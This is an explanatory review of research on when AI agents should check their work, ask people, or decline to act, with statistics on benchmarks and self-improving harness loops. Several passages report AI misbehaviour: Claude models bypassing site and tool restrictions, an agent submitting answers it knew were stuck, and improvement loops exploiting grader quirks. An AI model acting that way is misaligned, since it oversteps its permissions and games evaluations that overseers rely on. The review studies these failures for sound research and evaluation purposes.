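An agent that takes dozens of steps can check each of them, a few of them, or only the finished work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the 500 coding tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. At each checked step, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed up to five next actions and then judged which to take. In some settings, another model classified each step so that checks could be limited to one phase of the work, such as closeout, when the agent declares the task finished or wraps up.

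| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Closeout steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The gap between closeout checks and checks at every fifth step is 1.6 points, or eight tasks, with one run of each, which is weak evidence for Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of steps matters more than the number. The result without checks, averaged over three runs, was 75.47% ± 1.40. If 1.40 is the standard deviation of one run and the other settings vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. A gap of at least 1.6 points would then appear by chance about four times in ten, even if the two schedules were equally good. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would take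 about 12 runs of each schedule.

The same uncertainty applies to the 1.1-point gain over no checks, which may also be partly luck because closeout was the best of several settings. The effect on cost is clearer, since checking every step more than doubled it without a detectable gain in tasks solved. The cost given for closeout checks is an underestimate because it leaves out the model that classified the steps.

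The value of a check at one step depends on how much the possible actions differ:

value = expected chance of success with the best candidate − expected chance of success with a typical one.

If every candidate is equally good, comparing them adds nothing. The formula also assumes that the verifier always finds the best candidate, but a real verifier will sometimes choose a worse one.

Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to estimate when a comparison would help. It scores the agent's proposed action, and only a low score triggers a request for alternatives, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. With this method, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.20% ± 0.87 of tasks at 1.09 times the original cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 72.60% ± 0.53 to 74.27% ± 1.01 at 1.13 times the cost. If each average comes from three runs, the gains are about 1.8 and 2.5 times their standard errors.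 Both models improved, but so few runs cannot establish that the method helps. The researchers also chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 of the 500 test tasks.

Telling the agent about the verifier made it solve fewer tasks. When MiniMax-M2.7 could call the verifier as a tool and was instructed to propose varied alternatives, it solved only 69% to 70% of tasks, a drop much larger than the usual variation between runs. Zou and colleagues suggest that having to produce alternatives disrupted the agent's move from exploring the code to fixing it.

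Waiting for complete runs is expensive. Generating three full runs and choosing one with the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) solved 75.85% of tasks at 3.5 times the cost, while a perfect selector would have solved 82.2%. In that paper's own tests on command-line tasks, scoring each pair of runs 16 times instead of once raised the accuracy of picking the successful run only from 74.7% to 77.4%.

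A check near the end is also too late for some mistakes. In the customer-service experiment, the verifier could reject a result after the agent had issued a refund or cancelled an order, but the rejection did not reverse the action. An agent should therefore check before any action it cannot undo, wherever it comes in the task.

How often to check also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that strong models did better with infrequent checks, while weak models needed frequent ones. This fits the login example, where the same check helps an agent that succeeds 70% of the time but harms one that succeeds 95% of the time.

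### Checking only doubtful answers

An agent's overall success rate can hide large differences between its answers, some of which are easy to see. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used these differences to decide which answers a small model, Qwen3-4B, should check. For each check, they asked the model to test its answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed. They used a trained classifier to predict, from the problem and the first attempt, whether a check would repair the answer, and ran the check if it would.

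The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The researchers also tried doubling the token limit for the first attempt, with no check afterwards.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers made wrong | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
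| Longer first attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |

Selective checking cut harmful reversals by more than half, a statistically significant difference. It was also 0.8 points more accurate than checking everything, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). The longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens.

Most of the benefit came from the 45% of attempts that had hit the token limit. Checking all of these raised their accuracy from 12% to 49%. Attempts that finished normally were already 98% correct, and checking all of them lowered their accuracy slightly. A simple classifier that used signals such as whether the attempt had run out of tokens reached 75.9% overall, almost as good as the language model trained for the job.

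Two other sets of questions show how much the value of checking varies. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, checking every answer fixed as many as it spoiled, so accuracy stayed at 93.4%. Selective checking examined 3% of answers and reached 94.5%, but the longer first attempt did just as well with fewer tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

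### Other uses of the same budget

A check can be worth more than its cost and still be a worse choice than spending the same amount on a longer first attempt. In the login example, where 70% of fixes are correct, a check that costs 0.5 raises the expected value from 4 to 5.2. Spending that 0.5 on a longer first attempt, submitted without a check, gives the same expected value if it raises the success rate to 78.5%, and a higher one if the success rate rises further. Above 83%, adding the check as well would lower the expected value.

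The comparison changes if mistakes are more harmful. With a loss of 50 for a wrong fix, the check is worth 2.8, and the longer attempt must succeed 89% of the time to match it. A longer attempt reduces errors, but a check also gives the agent a reason to decline. Declining doesn't improve results on tests such as MATH500, which score a wrong answer the same as no answer. The result for the longer first attempt therefore applies best where mistakes do little harm.

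Another alternative is majority voting, which means generating several answers and taking the most common one. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared this with having a model write out checks of each answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, checking needed eight times as much computing to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. The models tested are old. Voting also works only when answers can be matched with one another, which is rarely possible for a long code change.

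The compute needed for a check also depends on the verifier. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a verifier that scores an answer directly uses much less compute than one that writes out its reasoning, which leaves more for new attempts.

Coding agents often use many tokens running their own checks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), instructions that discouraged two models from writing tests cut their input tokens by 49% and 33%. The models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks out of 500, but these differences could be due to chance. If the losses were real, the models without those instructions used about 12 million more input tokens for each extra task they solved. A developer can compare the cost of those tokens with the value of a solved task, or consider whether a stronger model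 would achieve more for the same money.

Agents do not reliably judge when a check is worthwhile. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that language-model agents chose poorly between gathering more information and acting, even in simple settings. They balanced cost and performance better when given explicit estimates of their uncertainty. Making those estimates requires data on how the check performs. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), which studied language models that criticise the choices made in automated machine learning, recommends comparing a system with and without the critic at the budget it will have in use. For a fair comparison, the version without the critic should be free to spend the whole budget on the task.

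## When should the agent ask a person or decline to act?

An agent that is still unsure of its work after checking it can act anyway, ask a person, or decline. A rule from early research on pattern recognition gives the level of doubt at which a machine should stop deciding for itself. The choice between asking and declining depends on whether a person can supply what the agent lacks.

### Chow's rule

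A machine that reads printed characters sometimes scans a smudge that could be a 3 or an 8. It can guess, or reject the character and leave it to a person. Chow (1970) described a rule for this choice in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The machine calculates the probability of each reading and rejects the character if the highest probability is below a fixed threshold. For a given share of rejected characters, no other rule makes fewer errors.

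The threshold depends on the costs. Highleyman (1962) used a cost of c for a mistake, a smaller cost of c₀ for a rejection, and zero for a correct reading. If the most probable reading has a probability of p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × c on average, so the machine should reject it when

1 − p > c₀ / c.

If a mistake is ten times as bad as declining to answer, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a rule of the same form for handing decisions to a person.

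Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If an operator lowers the highest acceptable chance of error from 21% to 19%, the machine might reject another 1% of cases. Each of those had about a 20% chance of error, so the share of all cases the machine gets wrong falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold, without anyone checking the answers.

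*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Language models often overestimate their own accuracy, so an agent that applies Chow's rule to its stated confidence will act too often.

### Choosing between asking and declining

In the login task, the agent might find some old accounts that have no password. It has to close them or leave them open for other programs that may still use them, and the code does not show which is right. A right choice gains 10, a wrong one loses 30, and declining gains 0. A question costs 2 of the owner's time. Let p be the chance that the agent's own guess is right, and q the chance that the owner's answer is right. If the agent follows the answer, the values are

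act = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

ask = 10q − 30(1 − q) − 2 = 40q − 32.

| Owner's chance of being right (q) | Value of asking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | Act if more than 90% sure, otherwise ask |
| 85% | 2 | Act if more than 80% sure, otherwise ask |
| 75% | −2 | Act if more than 75% sure, otherwise decline |

With no one to ask, the agent should act when p, its confidence that the action is right, is above 75%. If it can ask an owner whose answer is right with probability q = 95%, the threshold rises to 90%, because asking is a better alternative than declining. With gain G from a right action, loss L from a wrong one and a penalty h for asking, asking beats declining when q is above (L + h)/(G + L), which is 80% here. The agent's own confidence does not affect that choice. Asking beats acting when q exceeds p by more than h/(G + L), which is 5 points here.

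LookOut, the email assistant described earlier, asked users whether they wanted help. It did nothing when its confidence was low because asking someone who doesn't want help gains nothing. The value of asking therefore rises with p, the probability that the user wants help.

The agent also shouldn't always follow a person's answer. Suppose it was 85% sure that the accounts should be closed, and an owner who is right 90% of the time says to keep them. If the two make independent mistakes, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.135/(0.135 + 0.085), or 61%, that the owner is right. Neither choice reaches 75%, so the agent should show the owner the conflicting evidence before it changes anything.

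An agent can be stuck on a problem that no answer would solve. The table assumes the same gains and losses, and an owner who is right 95% of the time.

| Why the agent is stuck | In the login task | Act | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | It has a 50% chance of guessing correctly what to do with the old accounts | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| Low ability | It knows what the owner wants but would get it right 60% of the time | −6 | −2 | 0 |
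| Missing permission | Its fix is 98% likely to be right, but it needs approval, which the owner gives 70% of the time | Not allowed | 4.4 | 0 |
| Impossible task | The fault is in another company's code, which neither the agent nor the owner can change | −30 | −2 | 0 |

If an agent has low ability or the task is impossible, asking a question uses resources without teaching the agent anything useful, and it still declines. An agent that lacks the ability should instead consider handing the whole task to a stronger model or a person. If the task is impossible, the agent should decline and explain why, so that the owner can change the request.

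### Do agents notice what they don't know?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents ask about missing information. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are changes to software, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a database query in SQL. Human annotators took complete tasks and created three to five gaps, called blockers, in each.

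About 42% of the blockers are missing values. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in southern California. The researchers kept a task only if reference models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

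Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates the person. It compares each question with a list of the task's blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

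The benchmark scores questions on precision, the share that target a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent gets a low Ask-F1 if it asks about everything or almost nothing. For example, an agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

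The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when given all the missing information and then when given only the option to ask for it.

| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
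| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These models are several releases behind the best models of late 2026. The drop in solved tasks also makes their questioning look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 61.2% chance of finding each of four blockers, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks is close to that 36%.

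The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

### What needless questions cost

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a missed blocker may do far more harm than an unnecessary question. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude but solved fewer tasks, because Claude found more of the blockers. An operator who knows how much harm each kind of error does can compare agents more directly.

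In the example of the old accounts, an answer from an owner who is right 95% of the time is worth 8 units before subtracting anything for the trouble of asking. Claude needed about 1.8 questions for each useful one on the database tasks and 3.8 on the software tasks. If each question subtracts 2 units, a useful answer would subtract about 3.7 units at the database rate and 7.6 at the software rate, which makes asking barely better than declining at the software rate.

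Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. If the owner starts approving requests without reading them, and the accuracy of the answers falls from 95% to 80%, the value of asking drops from 6 to 0. HiL-Bench cannot measure this effect because its simulated person always has the right answer and never tires of questions.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these terms alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a blocker. A further reward for the share of blockers found lowers that threshold. The trained model improved on precision, recall and tasks solved, and training on one type of task also improved results on the other. The size of the improvement is uncertain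 because there were only 30 test tasks of each type.

### Telling tasks to do from tasks to decline

An agent could avoid every wrong action by refusing everything. To catch this, *AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. For example, an agent must check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing from it. In the task it should decline, the document is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

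An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the task that calls for action and refuses the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability a, regardless of the task, passes a × (1 − a) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. In the other 40.5% of pairs, Gemini acted when it should not have, failed to act when it should have, or both. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 40.5%, so at least one of them is above 20%. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Models that were better at solving tasks were not reliably better at declining when they should.

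Flawed tasks explain little of this. Three people independently reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94%, 96% and 98% of them as well designed. They rated the tasks, while a program and a language model graded what the agents did.

Some agents recognised the problem too late. One agent was asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the traveller with no flight. An agent should look up everything its later steps depend on before taking the first step it cannot reverse.

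When an agent should not act, the benchmark counts either a refusal or a request for clarification as correct. It therefore measures whether agents avoid acting, but not whether they ask when a person could help and decline when nobody can.

### Acting only while the error rate is under control

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, which agents rarely have. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead sets the confidence threshold from the errors observed so far. The method is intended for organisations such as hospitals, which might require that at most 5% of the answers a model releases fail an automatic check.

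The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The method tests 15 possible thresholds at once and keeps an e-process, the running score of evidence introduced earlier, for each. If an answer's confidence meets a threshold, that threshold's score is multiplied by

1 + λα if the answer passes the check, and 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails,

where α is the allowed error rate and λ is the size of the bet. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the score by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.6. A high score is evidence that the true error rate at that threshold is below 20%.

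Testing 15 thresholds gives 15 chances of a false result, so to keep the overall error rate at 5%, each score has to reach about 490 instead of the usual 20. With the stake above, reaching 490 takes 66 passes in a row, or about 180 answers if 10% fail. The method then uses the least strict threshold that has qualified, and it releases nothing until one does.

With high probability, the share of released answers that fail stays below α plus a margin at every point in the stream. The margin shrinks as more answers are released, so the guarantee is loose at first. The guarantee holds only if less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and changes in the model or its questions stay within limits.

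In tests on eight sets of specialist questions, the method kept the error rate within the limit in all 480 simulated streams. On one set of medical questions, where the limit was 20%, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. The method released 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 difficult orders. The method again stayed within every limit, but it released no answers in nine of the 16 orders.

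If the check can run before each release, an operator can hold back every answer that fails. The method is more useful when results arrive late or checks are too expensive to run every time. But fewer checks mean a longer wait, because only checked answers add evidence. In the example above, where 10% of answers fail, a threshold qualifies after about 180 checked answers. If the operator checks a random 10% of answers, the agent has to produce about 1,800. At 20 answers a day, that takes about three months instead of nine days.

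The guarantee covers only failures that the check detects, and the experiments used exact checks. An automatic judge with the login judge's error rates would reject 10% of correct work, so the method could not certify a 5% limit even if every answer were right.

### Stopping at a restriction

Confidence and a low error rate do not give an agent permission to act. For example, an agent may correctly work out how to get past a restriction without having the authority to do so. Chow's rule has no term for permission, so someone has to specify separately which actions need approval.

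Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exceeded such limits on real websites. The models accessed data that required a token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and got around limits in a web-access tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. These cases show that agents sometimes work around restrictions outside purpose-built tests, but they do not show how often this happens.

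According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, with the model working around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. The agents that kept trying to edit a locked folder in Chen and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly. At least one case had a different cause. A model told to stop before the final submission of a form submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. Marking the final step more clearly might have helped.

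Training may encourage persistence. If a model is rewarded for finishing a task and not penalized for breaking a restriction, working around the restriction is the better choice whenever it might succeed. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. Anthropic also tested automatic blocking tools on the reported cases. The tools stopped all of them, but this is limited evidence about workarounds that nobody has seen yet.

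Developers can test before release whether an agent ignores restrictions, but the results may not match real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or conceal obstacles from users. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests can help a developer choose between models even when they don't accurately predict how often an agent will ignore a restriction.

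## Can an agent tell whether a change to itself is an improvement?

An agent can make a lasting change to itself by rewriting its own instructions or code. The usual evidence for keeping such a change is a higher score on test tasks. In recent experiments this evidence has been weak, because scores varied by chance as much as a typical improvement raised them. Some large gains came from graders that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

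### Propose, score, keep

The agent changes its harness, which *RRSI* (2026) defines as everything around the model's weights: prompts, tools, memory, skills (files of instructions for a kind of task), and the code that controls when the agent plans, acts or stops. In the usual loop, a language model reads records of the agent's recent attempts and proposes a change. The agent then runs with the change on a set of tasks, and the loop keeps the change if the score rises. The next round usually uses the same tasks.

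*Self-Harness* (2026) reports that a loop of this kind raised scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average improvement on Terminal-Bench. They ran a loop on 45 tasks, chose the best harness using 10 others, and tested it on 34 that the loop had never used. The average success rate of three models was 63.2% with both the original harness and the new one.

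### Evaluation noise and differences between runs

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that these loops stall because the scores are too noisy to identify the better changes, even when the model has proposed some. It defines an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement that the evaluation can reliably tell from noise.

They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

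variance = σ² + τ².

Here σ is the evaluation noise, or how much the score varies when the same agent takes the same test again. The other part, τ, is how much true quality varies between agents that the same method produces. For example, two runs of a loop from the same starting prompt end with different prompts, and one may really be better.

The relative sizes of σ and τ vary widely. When GPT-5.4 nano used a method called GEPA to improve its prompt for the household tasks in ALFWorld, σ was 2.9 points and τ was 7.4. Testing one of the resulting prompts many times would give an accurate score for that prompt, but the next run of GEPA could still produce a much better or worse prompt. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on Terminal-Bench with ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from past tasks, σ was 4.5 points and the estimate of τ was zero.

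An agent deciding whether a new prompt is better than its old one has to account only for σ, while a developer deciding whether GEPA is a better method than ReasoningBank has to account for both.

Zeng and colleagues measured the two parts with 1,030 runs of seven methods, using six models and four benchmarks. In 171 published comparisons they collected from nine papers, the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. The table shows how many runs per method are needed to detect a lead of that size, using the earlier sample-size formula with σ² + τ² as the variance. The last column shows how often one run per method, scored once, identified the best of four methods that evolve prompts, skills or memory.

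| Benchmark | Runs per method, each result scored once | Runs per method, each result scored many times | Best of four methods identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

Guessing would identify the best method 25% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, repeated scoring reduces the number of runs needed from 23 to 3 because most of the variation there is evaluation noise.

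### Do the proposals include improvements?

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a model can propose useful changes by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%.

Most of that rise would be expected even if all the skills were equally good, because the best of 100 noisy results looks good by chance. A simulation of that case gave 58.4%, which leaves 3.4 points as evidence that the skills differ. Under other statistical assumptions, that gap ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points, and at 2.2 the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Some of the skills were probably useful, but their advantage was modest.

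Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that succeeded in 57.5% of its 160 attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could be expected to beat the average by up to about 10 points over 160 attempts.

### Why one run cannot pick the better skill

The researchers used a second set of 100 skills to test whether common selection methods could find the better ones. For each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks, a selector saw the first run with each skill, and the researchers used the remaining runs to measure the skill's true quality. The automatic judge, also DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the trajectory without being told the outcome. The researchers also tested the rules that several methods use themselves, including SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill file over several rounds.

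| Basis for selection | Chose the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Outcome of one run | 49.7% ± 1.9 |
| Outcomes of two runs, with SkillOpt-Lite's or GEPA's own rule | 48.6% ± 2.6 |
| Judge scores each trajectory separately | 45.4% ± 4.5 |
| Judge compares two trajectories | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| Judge diagnoses errors, then gives a score | 46.9% ± 3.5 |

None of these did better than a coin flip. For a single outcome, the reason is arithmetic. Suppose one skill succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. The better skill alone succeeds in 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5% of comparisons, and the worse one alone in 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail. If a coin flip settles these ties, the better skill wins 27.5% + 25% = 52.5% of the time. In general, its chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference in success rates.

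The answers treated as correct were also uncertain, because they came from only 7 to 14 further runs per skill and task. This pulls any selector's measured accuracy towards 50%.

A real loop usually combines results from many tasks, which gives it more evidence. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, the variance of a single attempt at a given task was about 0.073. With one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, an agent's score has a standard deviation of √(0.073/18), or 6.4 points, and the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 9.0 points. A skill that is truly 5 points better would then get the higher score about 71% of the time.

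Even that may not justify keeping the change, because the base rate matters here, as it did for the judge's verdict. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

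Suppose that 20% of proposed changes help by 5 points and the other 80% hurt by 5 points. With the Terminal-Bench noise, the probability that a change with a higher score is really an improvement is

0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.29) = 0.38.

If the gain and loss are equal and making the change takes no resources, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should reject the change despite its higher score.

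### How selection errors build up

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favours candidates whose scores were raised by luck. If four candidates are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the highest score will be about 6.6 points too high on average. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

Zeng and colleagues measured its effect by retesting 119 agent versions that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had produced on Terminal-Bench. These loops had scored each version once per task, and the researchers scored it eight times on the same 18 tasks. By the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. On retesting, the change ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points.

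Larger test sets reduce the overestimate. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final score inside the loop exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

Lucky scores also block later improvements. In some of Zeng and colleagues' runs, an ordinary skill scored around 80% by chance and became the version to beat. Better candidates could not match that score, and the loop stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 validation runs per candidate instead of using one reduced the noise and raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score from 64.8% to 72.7%.

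Each round builds on the changes kept in the previous one, so the runs diverged even though they all started from the same agent. By the final round, their true success rates had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found similar instability in agents that learn by saving notes as they work through a series of web tasks. They ran ReasoningBank and another memory method three times each, with GPT-5 mini. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent without memory, though this count is only suggestive because there were so few runs. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

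The order of the tasks mattered too. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant. In two shuffled orders, it lost 4.5 points on average. On a second benchmark with visual tasks, however, it stayed slightly ahead of the agent without memory in every order.

An early accidental success can teach an agent a wrong lesson that it keeps using. When a map site was slow to load, the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere, which sometimes gave an acceptable answer. The agent saved this trick, and the earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the trick on later tasks. Neither memory method tests a note before saving it, so these failures come from keeping too much rather than from misreading a comparison.

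### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and looked for a one-sentence instruction that could explain each. They then added only that sentence to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain exceeded 3 points, the sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the gain.

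Most of these sentences exploited a quirk in the grading. The researchers fixed the graders and rescored the same agents. The table shows four examples with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | What the sentence told the agent to do | Original gain | Gain from the sentence alone | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Write numbers instead of formulas, which the grader read as empty cells | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
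| OfficeQA | Give only the bare value | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (research-level multiple choice) | Choose the option saying that a stronger result can be proved | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several articles) | Give the shortest possible answer | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |

On the benchmarks that were repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. In LiveMathematicianBench, the "stronger result" option was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared, so an agent could answer those questions without doing any mathematics. The repaired score uses only questions without that option.

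Some of these shortcuts would do more harm than others. Giving a bare value is a reasonable response to a strict answer format, but it does not make an agent better at reading Treasury documents. Writing numbers instead of formulas can make the work worse, because 151 of the 281 spreadsheet test tasks ask for a formula.

Noisy selection helps explain why loops find shortcuts so readily. Under the original spreadsheet grader, avoiding formulas raised scores by about 30 points, enough to stand out in a single test, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. Under the repaired grader, it raised scores by only about 6 points, or two or three tasks in a validation set of 39, and 2 of 12 new agents kept the habit.

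More runs cannot fix this problem. Averaging many scores from the original spreadsheet grader would give a precise estimate of a gain that mostly disappears when the grader reads formulas properly. Even the repaired grader accepts a typed number where the user asked for a formula, because it compares values.

Testing on new tasks may not expose a shortcut either, if every task in the benchmark shares it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, built a set of accounting tasks with known shortcuts. One method of improving the harness raised scores on new tasks by 11.7 points, but by only 3.0 once the researchers removed the shortcuts. On real coding tasks, the same method's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points when they changed only the formatting of the request and the order of fields in tool output. That drop equals five of 105 attempts on 21 tasks, so the accounting result is stronger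 evidence.

### Where improvements are easier to detect

Scores can show that an improvement is real if it is large enough. In ALFWorld, the original agent remembered only its last two steps. Two methods that rewrite the harness raised success by 16 to 32 points with two of the models, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this memory limit. The HotpotQA gains that survived repair also had a clear cause, since the agents had become better at finding the relevant articles.

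*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that validation scores could be useful even though only 55 of 388 proposed skills set a new best score in validation. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a new skill scored higher than the original in validation, and nine of those 11 skills also did better on the test. The largest gains, 29 to 38 points, were on SpreadsheetBench, where Zeng and colleagues found the formula shortcut, though the two teams may not have used the same grader. On a set of mathematics problems, the selected skills raised scores by 22.6 and 10.4 points with two models and lowered them by 6.6 with a third.

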